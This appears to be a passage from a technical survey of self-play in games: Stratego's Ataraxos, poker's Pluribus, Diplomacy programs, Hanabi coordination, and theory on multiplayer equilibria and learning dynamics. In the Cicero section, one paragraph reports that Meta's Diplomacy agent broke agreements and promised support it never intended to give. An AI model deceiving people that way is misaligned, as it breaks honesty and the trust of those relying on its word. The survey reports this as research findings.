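Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, at a small fraction of the cost. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. Both learn from self-play with a policy-gradient method based on MMD. The magnet for the moves is a player that picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it.

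The schedule is the main innovation. Early in training the magnet is strong and the updates are large, and both then shrink. Large updates would send the strategies spiralling outward if the magnet were weak, while a strong magnet late in training would keep the program playing too randomly. When Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues weakened the magnet too quickly, the program improved fast but then lost most of its randomness, after which it could learn little and was often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the program stayed weaker than it could have been.

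After self-play, the team trained a third network, the belief network, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from games in which Ataraxos played itself, where the true ranks were on record. Given what a player has seen so far, it fills in the hidden pieces one at a time, so it can produce as many plausible arrangements as the search needs. Ataraxos then chooses a move as follows:

1. Sample arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network.
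2. For each move under consideration, play it in these imagined positions and let the move network continue for both sides.
3. Average the network's forecasts of the result at the positions reached.
4. Use the averages as payoffs in one more MMD step, which changes the strategy only for the current position.
5. Pick a move at random from the new strategy.

Poker programs solve part of the game again during play, whereas this search makes one further learning update with better information. It also assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. The team measured the importance of each part with Elo ratings from games between versions:

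| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with guesses based on a random player instead of the learned belief network | 2148 |
| Search with no penalty for moving away from the move network's strategy | 1733 |

The last row shows a risk of using search in games with hidden information. Without a limit on the step, the search relied on quirks in how the move network would continue the game, and other opponents didn't have those quirks.

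Ataraxos played 163 million self-play games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. Training took a week on 16 graphics processors, plus four days on four processors for the belief network, and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Part of the saving comes from their faster simulator, which handles millions of moves a second. The learning method was probably also much more efficient, since Ataraxos needed far fewer games.

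In 2025 the program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. At that year's world championship, it played 40 demonstration games, winning 38 and losing 2. The same approach beat top humans at Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and set records among programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi.

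### What twenty games can show

Niemeijer had good conditions for finding a weakness. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study its play between games, and received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash, thought this was a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. So the result is much better evidence of strength than DeepNash's ranking.

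It still puts no upper limit on exploitability, because an opponent's average result gives only a lower limit, as with KataGo. Niemeijer averaged −0.7, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, but exploitability is never negative, so that lower limit adds no information. His one win doesn't reveal a weakness either, because even a perfect Stratego player would lose some games by guessing wrong about hidden pieces.

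An opponent trained specifically against Ataraxos, like the adversary that beat KataGo, would be a much harder test than a human champion. Even that opponent could miss a weakness that a better attacker would find. Measuring exploitability exactly requires calculating the best reply over the whole game, which is infeasible for Stratego, so researchers have to use smaller games to do it.

### Policy gradients against game theory

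Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, which Straka cited in support of using a generic method for Generals.io. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information sets, yet the calculation takes less than two minutes on an ordinary computer.

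Rudolph and colleagues hypothesized that generic policy gradient methods deserved a better reputation. These methods usually add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and has much the same effect as a uniform magnet. They also limit the size of each update, so they have all three parts of MMD. But researchers had usually set the bonus at a level suited to single-agent problems, which Rudolph and colleagues suspected was too low for games.

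They compared three generic methods with four designed for games. The generic methods were MMD, the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a variant of PPO called PPG. The game-specific methods were R-NaD, PSRO, neural fictitious self-play and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three runs each, then ran the best five settings ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs.

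None of the four specialized methods outperformed the generic ones. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO in most. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play sometimes matched the generic methods but usually did worse. The three generic methods were about equal. Matches between the trained programs produced similar results.

The policy gradients that did well had a strong entropy bonus, which provides the damping that stops the strategies from spiralling outward, so their success doesn't show that self-play no longer needs game theory. It does suggest that a program can get this damping without computing best replies, keeping a population or estimating regret at every information set.

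Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits on how far their result generalizes. Four of the five games are fairly similar, and they tested only one version each of PSRO, fictitious play and CFR, though dozens exist. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, and some methods might have caught up later. Because they expected the specialized methods to do worse, they asked readers to scrutinize their tuning, and they published all the settings and code needed to do so.

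### What has changed since

A uniform magnet has a weakness that may not have shown up in these five games. Suppose a decision has three good actions, each worth 0, and 97 bad ones, each worth −1. With a strength of 0.25, a player at rest under a uniform magnet uses each bad action only $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, as often as a good one, but the bad actions together make up 37% of play. Weakening the magnet fixes this, but it also removes the force that kept the player mixing among the good actions.

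In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) instead let the magnet follow the learner, by using a network whose parameters are a moving average of the learner's recent parameters. As the learner stops using bad actions, the magnet gradually stops pulling it towards them. They tested this on rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, Kuhn poker and a small card game called Goofspiel. They then made the games harder, first by adding a losing "forfeit" action and then by requiring players to walk across a grid to choose an action, or forfeit if they failed to arrive.

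In the ordinary games, the moving magnet did about as well as a uniform one or better, and its advantage was clearer in the harder versions. When players had to walk to choose rock, paper or scissors, the learner with the moving magnet converged within 2 million steps. With a uniform magnet that weakened at a steady rate, the learner made no progress for about 7 million steps. The magnet, an average of the learner's parameters, was often less exploitable than the learner itself, so averaging parameters can work well in practice even though it doesn't produce the average strategy.

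Another approach to hard exploration is to start some training games from positions chosen in advance. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that this can greatly lower exploitability for the same amount of computing, but can also bias the equilibrium the program learns. The best play from a position with hidden information depends on how the players would have reached it, and an artificial start changes that. The paper also gives a way to reduce the bias.

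Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard way policy gradients judge a move is noisy in games with hidden information. It relies on what happened in the rest of a sampled game. Good players keep randomizing in these games, so a move can look good or bad merely because of which later moves they happened to pick. This noise remains even when the program's forecasts are exact. Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, instead averages over the moves the players could have chosen later, using a network that estimates the value of each.

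VRPO keeps the uniform magnet and adds about 5% to the computation. In three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, its exploitability was more than 15% below that of PPO, PPG and MMD. It also beat the poker program Slumbot without any search, winning 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, though the uncertainty of 19 thousandths makes the size of its advantage unclear. The other large test was dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player faces two who cooperate without seeing each other's cards. VRPO beat PerfectDou, the best earlier program that Fan and Farina tested against, but the convergence proofs for R-NaD and MMD cover only two players and so don't apply to this game.

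## What should a program aim for with three or more players?

The guarantees behind the poker and Stratego programs hold only for two players. With three or more, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its user anything, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Developers have still built programs that beat professionals at six-player poker and do well at the seven-player board game Diplomacy. They aimed to do well against the players their programs would meet, rather than to find an unbeatable strategy.

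### Where the guarantee breaks

Three players each choose A or B. If all three agree, nobody pays anything. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, already used a majority game to show how much a third player changes, and Jin, in *Beyond Equilibrium Learning*, uses one with these payoffs. Each player earns:

| | Both others play A | One plays A, one B | Both others play B |
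|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| **B** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

All three playing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is all three playing B, since anyone who switched alone would lose 2. But a player who has learned to play A loses 2 every round against two players who have learned to play B, although all three are using equilibrium strategies. No strategy guarantees that a player will avoid an average loss, either. Tossing a fair coin has the best worst case, and it still loses 1 per round on average against two opponents who agree on a side.

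In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt an equilibrium player only by switching to a strategy that earns the opponent more, and in equilibrium no such strategy exists. In the majority game, the two opponents can earn more by switching from A to B together. This is possible in a Nash equilibrium because the definition requires only that no player can gain by switching alone.

A single opponent who changes strategy can also hurt a player in equilibrium. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other, so their gains and losses cancel out. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, player 1 takes one point from player 0 but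 loses one to player 2, so player 1's total stays the same.

The step from low regret to equilibrium also fails. Its proof relies on a fixed strategy having the same average payoff against a series of opposing strategies as it has against the average of those strategies. Suppose a player's two opponents both play A in odd rounds and both play B in even rounds. Always playing A then earns 0 and −2 in turn, an average of −1. But each opponent's average strategy is to play A or B with equal probability, and against two opponents who do that independently, always playing A earns 0 on average. The payoffs differ because averaging each opponent's strategy separately loses the correlation between their moves.

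### Which equilibrium?

In two-player zero-sum games, players can take their strategies from different equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm show how this fails with more players, using the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from each other. With three players, any even spacing is an equilibrium. On a clock face, the first player might work out the equilibrium 12–4–8 and stand at 12, the second 2–6–10 and stand at 6, and the third 9–1–5 and stand at 5. Each has followed an equilibrium, but the second and third are next to each other and would rather move.

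A game can have many equilibria, and choosing one is called equilibrium selection. Gemp and colleagues describe a method that starts from a quantal response equilibrium in which players choose almost at random, then follows how that equilibrium changes as the players get better at choosing. The method approximated the equilibrium at the end of this path in a game of seven players with 21 actions each, whose full payoff table would have over 12 billion entries. Another of their methods picks the correlated equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly, by a particular measure.

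Such a rule solves the problem only if all the players use it. In the majority game, A and B are interchangeable, so the path that starts from random play can stay there. It then ends with everybody tossing a coin, and a player who does that loses an average of 1 a round against two opponents who always play A.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm wanted a six-player poker program that consistently beat people, including top professionals. They wrote in 2019 that their goal "should not be a specific game-theoretic solution concept".

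The program Pluribus learned no-limit Texas hold'em from self-play alone. Like Libratus, its two-player predecessor, it used a version of CFR that samples parts of the game tree. Early in training, it gave later iterations more weight, so the first, nearly random hands soon had little influence. It also skipped actions with very negative regret in 95% of iterations. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

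Pluribus follows the resulting blueprint in the first betting round and mostly searches after that. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, but this takes too long with six players, so Pluribus has to stop earlier and estimate the value of the positions it has reached.

A search needs more than one estimate of each position's value. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will reply with the uniform equilibrium strategy. All three throws look equally good, so the player might throw Rock every time and lose to Paper. In its search, Pluribus therefore lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A lopsided strategy scores badly because an opponent can switch to a continuation that punishes it. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would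 do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal too much about its cards.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. After a statistical correction for luck, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson then each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not deliberately team up. The copies won by an average of 32 thousandths, with a standard error of 15. Both results passed a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. Still, its margin in the main test is less than two standard errors from zero, so the size of that margin is very uncertain. Ferguson's loss on its own could have been bad luck.

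With any number of players, CFR still drives average regret to zero and stops playing actions that are always worse than some alternative, but neither property implies that Pluribus would beat professionals.

### Why did it work?

Poker may be less like the majority game than its number of players suggests. MacQueen and Wright study games that split into separate two-player games, so that a player's payoff is the sum of what they win or lose against each opponent. In these games, if all the players' payoffs add up to a constant, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. The majority game can't be split this way. When a player chooses A, one opponent's switch from A to B raises that player's payoff by 1 if the other opponent plays A, but lowers it by 3 if the other opponent plays B. In separate two-player games, the switch would change the payoff by the same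 amount whatever the other opponent played.

Splitting isn't enough on its own. The game with the two attackers does split, yet its equilibrium leaves player 0 exposed, because each attacker could gain in the two-player game against player 0 considered separately. MacQueen and Wright therefore add the condition that the players also be close to equilibrium within each pair. Suppose a game with $n$ players has payoffs within $\delta$ of a suitable splitting game, and no player can gain more than $\gamma$ in any of the two-player games. A strategy learned through self-play then does worse against new opponents than in training by at most

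$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

Six-player hold'em is too large to check, so they tested a three-player version of Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game, with eight cards instead of the usual six. Among the strategies that CFR+ learned, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were about two and a half times the largest losses they found when strategies from separate runs played each other. They conjecture that good players of six-player hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into pairs. This is plausible, particularly because many hands come down to two players after the others fold. But the Leduc opponents had all learned by the same method, so the test gives little evidence of how well the strategies would do against weak or colluding players.

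Pluribus's search had no safety guarantee either. In two-player games, safe subgame solving never makes a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. With a third player, value can move between the opponents. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a program's new strategy takes 1 from one opponent and gives 1 to another. The first opponent can now gain 1 by switching actions, although no player could gain by switching under the blueprint. Checking the first opponent's best reply doesn't reveal the problem, because that reply earns no more than the opponent got under the blueprint. The problem shows up in the other opponent's payoff, which is higher than before.

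Li and Huang measure the largest amount that any single player could gain by switching alone, and call it the gap. They prove that searching can raise it by at most

$$A+\Theta+\sum_q M_q+\varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is what the program could have gained by improving on the blueprint in this part of the game, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the new strategy falls short of that gain. $M_q$ is how much more opponent $q$ can now earn than under the blueprint, and $\Theta$ is zero if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. A program can calculate this bound after each search and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high.

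Without the check, 80% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% in three-player Leduc raised the gap by more than a small tolerance. The check stopped all such updates, and it let through 41% of the updates from a standard search method in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. Li and Huang haven't tested it on full-size poker. A small gap also gives no protection against two opponents who move together, as in the majority game, where all-A has a gap of zero.

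Others have also extended two-player methods to more players in the hope that they will still work. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, to Liar's Poker with several players. One version rescales the penalties so that the players' payoffs in the modified game still add up to zero.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is much less likely to split into pairs. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centres. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit usually needs another unit's support to push out a defender, and the supporting order must match the attack exactly. Cooperating players must therefore agree on which unit attacks, which supports and where. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they must rely on shared habits.

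In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ combinations of orders to choose from in a turn. DORA considers a short list of them, computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn and adds good replies that the list had missed, as in the double oracle method. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

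In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one copy of a program play against six copies of another. If all seven players scored equally, each would get 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that starts from a network trained on human games. The "human-started" program learned from human games before it trained against itself.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the one |
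|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly against six copies of the other, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Even two DORA runs with different random seeds did badly among copies of each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplomacy probably has several incompatible equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough to beat people at it. The program that started from human play did far better against SearchBot, which suggests that the starting point affects which equilibrium a program learns.

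### Staying close to human play

A program can start from human habits and still lose them as it trains. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that prevents this by penalizing the program for leaving human play. They first train a network to imitate people. Its strategy, $\tau_i$, serves as an anchor, and the program seeks a high value of

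$$u_i(x_i,x_{-i})-\lambda_i D(x_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

The penalty has the same form as the term that pulls a strategy towards the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, but here the magnet is imitated human play instead of a uniform strategy. Against fixed opponents, the program's strategy therefore settles where $x_i(a)$ is proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda_i}$.

Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the search finds that the rarer order is worth 0.1 more. The program then uses the rarer order 11% of the time with $\lambda=1$, 23% with $\lambda=0.1$, and almost always with $\lambda=0.01$. With a small $\lambda$, the program can correct clear mistakes but still follows human habit when two orders are about equally good.

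With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human orders in no-press Diplomacy about as well as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against six copies of it. With $\lambda=0.001$, it was slightly better than search without a penalty at both predicting human orders and scoring points. Jacob and colleagues also ran games with players drawn at random from eight programs. piKL scored 32.9% and its closest rival, which used regret matching with no penalty, scored 31.3%, so the penalty did not hurt piKL in these games and probably helped a little.

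*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extended the anchor to self-play training. Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and finished first and third by Elo rating.

### Cicero

Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates in English. Its planning component uses piKL to predict each player's moves, given the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes messages that fit the plan. Meta's team reported in *Science* that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

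Cicero's success may owe little to negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and analysed the messages separately from the moves. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was poor at persuading and deceiving them. They attribute its success to strategy. *AI Deception* (2023) documents games in which Cicero broke agreements, including one where it promised support it never intended to give. The two accounts can both be right, because planning good moves is enough to make a program break its promises, even if it lacks the skill with words needed to manipulate people.

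Newer work relies less on human data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes Richelieu, a 2024 agent that improves by self-play, and DipLLM, which needs very little extra training on the game. The paper also presents a test system that lets any language model play the full game.

### Good partners in Hanabi

In Hanabi, all players are on the same team and share one score of up to 25, which they earn by playing the cards of each of five colours in order. Each player sees everyone's cards but their own, and the team has a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Good teams use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. They might agree, for example, that a hint about red means "play your newest card".

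Ataraxos's training method set its Hanabi record with programs that played with partners from the same training. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues used a harder test called cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents that came close to a perfect score with their own partners often scored very little with each other. MacQueen and Wright explain that one run can settle on conventions that an agent from another run doesn't understand. In their experiments, a toy version of Hanabi was much further than Leduc from splitting into stable pairs, and strategies learned by self-play did badly with new partners.

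Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which a simple game illustrates. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both are paid: 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the first nine. Two separate runs pick the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average payoff of about 0.11. Other-play trains the agent with a partner whose interchangeable options have been shuffled:

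$$\max_x\;\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[u(x,\phi(x))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. A favourite among the first nine levers now matches the partner's choice only a ninth of the time. The tenth lever can't be confused with any other, so the agent learns to choose it and earns 0.9.

In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colours, so conventions that give red a special meaning stop working and only those that treat all colours alike still work. This raised cross-play scores sharply. But other-play removes only conventions that depend on symmetries the designers know about, and it needs a partner who reasons in a similar way, whereas people bring their own habits.

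Human data can supply those habits. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses piKL to imitate Hanabi players of different strengths, then trains a partner for them while keeping it close to human play. Another option is to train with many different artificial partners. Gemp and colleagues report that this needed no human games and worked well with both unfamiliar programs and people in the cooking game Overcooked.

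### Aiming for an equal share

The Diplomacy table uses one seventh of the points, an equal share, as its standard of comparison. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes an equal share the goal in symmetric games, where every player has the same options and payoffs depend on which choices are made, not on who makes them. If the payoffs of $n$ players always add up to $C$, a program should earn at least $C/n$ on average. In a zero-sum game, $C$ is 0, so the program should not lose on average.

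No strategy can guarantee this against every opponent. Suppose the payments in the majority game are reversed, so the odd one out collects 1 from each of the others. If one opponent always plays A and the other always plays B, the third player always matches one of them and pays 1. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that all opponents use the same strategy. But even opponents who do so can exploit a player in the original majority game if they know the player's mixture. They can both choose the side the player uses less often and make the player lose on average. So the opponents must also change slowly enough for the program to learn what they are doing.

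Under these two conditions an equal share is always available. If all the opponents use a mixture $y$, the program can use $y$ too, and by symmetry everyone then earns zero on average. In symbols,

$$\min_y\max_x u_1(x,y,\dots,y)=0,$$

but in the majority game, reversing the order gives

$$\max_x\min_y u_1(x,y,\dots,y)=-1.$$

In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem says that a player can guarantee the same expected payoff whether it chooses its mixed strategy before or after its opponent does. With three or more players, the program has to observe its opponents before it can be sure of its share.

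A large gaming site that seats people at random comes close to meeting the first condition, because facing $n-1$ strangers is on average almost the same as facing $n-1$ copies of the site's average player. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and there are $N$ people in the pool, the difference in expected payoff is at most $2(n-2)^2/N$. For six-player games and 10,000 people, that is 0.0032. One newcomer is also unlikely to change the average player quickly. The guarantee applies only to the average over many tables, so the program can still lose at any one of them.

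Multiplicative weights is enough against a pool of opponents that never changes. Some fixed action always earns at least zero, so a program with low external regret earns at least close to zero per game, and any shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ games. If the pool changes, the best action may change with it, so Ge and colleagues use a method that competes with the best action in each round. If the payoffs of the actions shift by a total of $V$ over the $T$ games, the program falls short of those best actions by roughly $(V/T)^{1/3}$ per game.

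The program can also copy what one opponent did in the previous round. This loses at most $(V+1)/T$ per game, because the copied action comes from the mixture the whole pool was using in that round. With $V=100$ and $T=100{,}000$ games, that is at most about 0.001, compared with a shortfall of around 0.1 for the more elaborate method. But copying only breaks even, while the elaborate method can profit from opponents' mistakes. Ge and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on either result in the worst case.

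The experiments used the kinds of self-play found in earlier programs for poker, mahjong and Diplomacy. In the majority game, the opponents played a fixed mix of 49% A and 51% B, so B was slightly better. Self-play chose A in about half of the runs, even when it started from the opponents' exact strategy. Multiplicative weights, which trained against the opponents themselves, always chose B.

The second game had 30 players and three actions. B was the best action if more than 20% of players chose A, and otherwise C was. The opponents chose A 39.9% of the time and B 60%, so B was best. In self-play, all the copies moved away from A together, which made C the best action among the copies, and self-play ended up with C. The real opponents still chose A as often as before, so self-play lost 12.67 a game, while multiplicative weights chose B and won 1.

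Some of the self-play versions had a piKL-style penalty for deviating from the opponents' strategy, and they failed too. But the penalties were weak. In the majority game, the strongest had $\lambda=0.01$. A strong enough penalty would have kept the program close to its opponents' mixture and to an equal share. The experiments also left out search and gave every program exact knowledge of the opponents. They are good evidence that these training recipes can fail, but they don't show how often the recipes fail in games people play.

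This approach gives up protection against opponents who adapt. In both games, all the learned strategies, including those from multiplicative weights, lost as much as the rules allow when the opponents were chosen to beat them. The theory also treats each complete strategy as one action, which is impractical for a game as large as poker. Finally, it assumes that the rest of the pool reacts slowly. If everyone in the pool followed the same advice and kept adjusting to the others, the average strategy might change too quickly for anyone to learn it.

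## Can any learning rule be relied on to reach a Nash equilibrium?

In two-player zero-sum games, even simple learning rules make the players' average play converge to equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved this in 1951 for fictitious play, in which each player makes the best reply to how often the opponent has chosen each move so far. Nobody has found a practical rule that does the same in every game. The reasons include what players know about each other and how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium.

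### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley published the first counterexample in 1964. His game is rock-paper-scissors with the actions relabelled, where a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Paper** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Scissors** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players play each action a third of the time. Each then wins a third of the rounds, so their payoffs add up to 2/3.

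Under fictitious play, each player throws whatever beats the opponent's most frequent throw so far. Suppose the row player is throwing Rock and the column player Scissors. The row player wins every round, but each Rock adds to the column player's count, and eventually the column player switches to Paper. Now the column player wins until the row player switches to Scissors. Play goes round six outcomes, with the row player's throw first:

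Rock–Scissors → Rock–Paper → Scissors–Paper → Scissors–Rock → Paper–Rock → Paper–Scissors → Rock–Scissors.

Each switch takes longer than the last because recent play has to outweigh a longer history. In the long run, each outcome lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before (the factor $r$ satisfies $r^3=r^2+1$), so each full circuit takes almost ten times as long as the previous one. The average doesn't settle either, since each throw's share of a player's history keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

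The circuit contains no ties, so the two players' payoffs add up to 1 in every round. Each player's running average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the 1/3 each would get at equilibrium. Both players are better off because they fail to converge, and someone who predicted equilibrium would be wrong about their payoffs as well as their play.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

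Shapley's example concerns one rule. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell, the economists behind regret matching, proved a result about a large class of them. They called a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everybody's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others:

$$\dot x_i=F_i(x_1,\dots,x_n;\,u_i).$$

Fictitious play, multiplicative weights and policy gradient are all uncoupled, meaning that a player's learning rule doesn't depend on the other players' payoff functions. This restriction is realistic for people too, since they seldom know exactly what others want. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no smooth uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

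Matching pennies shows why. The matcher is indifferent between heads and tails when the mismatcher shows heads half the time. How often the matcher shows heads in equilibrium depends on the mismatcher's payoffs. It is half the time in the usual game, but it could be 40% or 60% with different payoffs. The matcher's rule can't take those payoffs into account, so to keep the matcher's strategy unchanged at the equilibrium of each version, it must keep it unchanged at all of these points, whichever version is being played.

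Neither the matcher's speed nor the mismatcher's therefore responds to small changes in that player's own strategy. In the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$, which governs small deviations from equilibrium, every diagonal entry is zero. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues here, which are the rates at which deviations grow or shrink, sum to zero. If some deviations shrink exponentially, others must grow, and the rule then can't return the players to equilibrium from every direction.

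This argument works by changing one player's payoffs while keeping the other's fixed. Players who know their game is zero-sum can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own, so the argument doesn't rule out the convergent methods used for Stratego.

### Random search and longer memories

Players can get round the theorem by searching at random. Under a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2006, a player repeats an action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and the player's own action was a best reply to the others. Otherwise the player picks at random. If the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, the players eventually play one twice in a row and stay there. Other random rules can handle mixed strategies. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that such rules can converge almost surely to approximate equilibria.

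This search can be slow. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the players need about a million rounds to hit it twice in a row by chance. A better search method can't always avoid the delay. Hart and Yishay Mansour showed that, to reach an equilibrium, players who start out knowing only their own payoffs may have to exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of players.

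Another escape is to give the players more memory. In a higher-order rule, a player's next move depends on stored quantities as well as on current strategies. For example, a player can keep a smoothed record $z$ of the payoffs $p$ and react to a forecast:

$$\dot z=\lambda(p-z),\qquad \hat p=p+\gamma\lambda(p-z)\approx p(t+\gamma).$$

The difference between $p$ and $z$ shows which way the payoffs are moving, so $\hat p$ estimates their values a time $\gamma$ ahead. Optimistic multiplicative weights does the same in discrete steps.

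Forecasting works in some games and fails in others. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each wants to show the opposite side of a coin from the next player. In equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. If $w_i$ is player $i$'s deviation from equilibrium, gradient play gives $\dot w_i=-k\,w_{i+1}$, where $k$ grows with the stakes, and the players' strategies spiral away from equilibrium. With a perfect forecast, they spiral toward it if $k\gamma$ is above one half and away from it if $k\gamma$ is below one half. When the stakes are low, strategies change slowly, so the forecast strategies are too close to the current ones to help. For any fixed $\gamma$, the rule therefore fails when the stakes are small enough.

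Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this pattern is general. For any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, some higher-order version of gradient play converges to it from nearby. But each such rule fails in some other game with a single equilibrium, which they construct by rescaling a game like the one above. A designer who knows the game can tune a rule to it, but players who don't know the game can't tell which rule to use. To converge to the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game such as the battle of the sexes, a rule must also be internally unstable, meaning that its stored quantities can grow without bound on their own. Toonsi and Shamma consider such a rule unsuitable as a model of learning.

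### Where ordinary learners can settle

Many no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, belong to a family called follow the regularized leader. The player chooses the strategy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a fixed penalty that favours mixing. This penalty matters less as payoffs accumulate, whereas the Stratego programs applied a penalty at every step.

These learners can settle reliably only on strict equilibria, where any player who switched strategy alone would do worse. A strict equilibrium is always pure, meaning that no player randomizes. Flokas and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in essentially every game, an equilibrium in which some player randomizes is not a stable resting point for these learners. In the battle of the sexes, they can settle on both players going to the opera or both going to the football, but not on the mixed equilibrium. Shapley's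 game has no strict equilibrium, so they cannot settle reliably there.

The replicator dynamic, the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights, shows the reason. For any two of a player's actions,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i(a)}{x_i(b)}=u_i(a,x_{-i})-u_i(b,x_{-i}).$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the player's own strategy. A set of starting points therefore keeps the same volume in these logarithms as it moves, so it can't shrink onto a mixed equilibrium. A pure equilibrium is infinitely far away on this scale, so the set can move towards it forever without shrinking.

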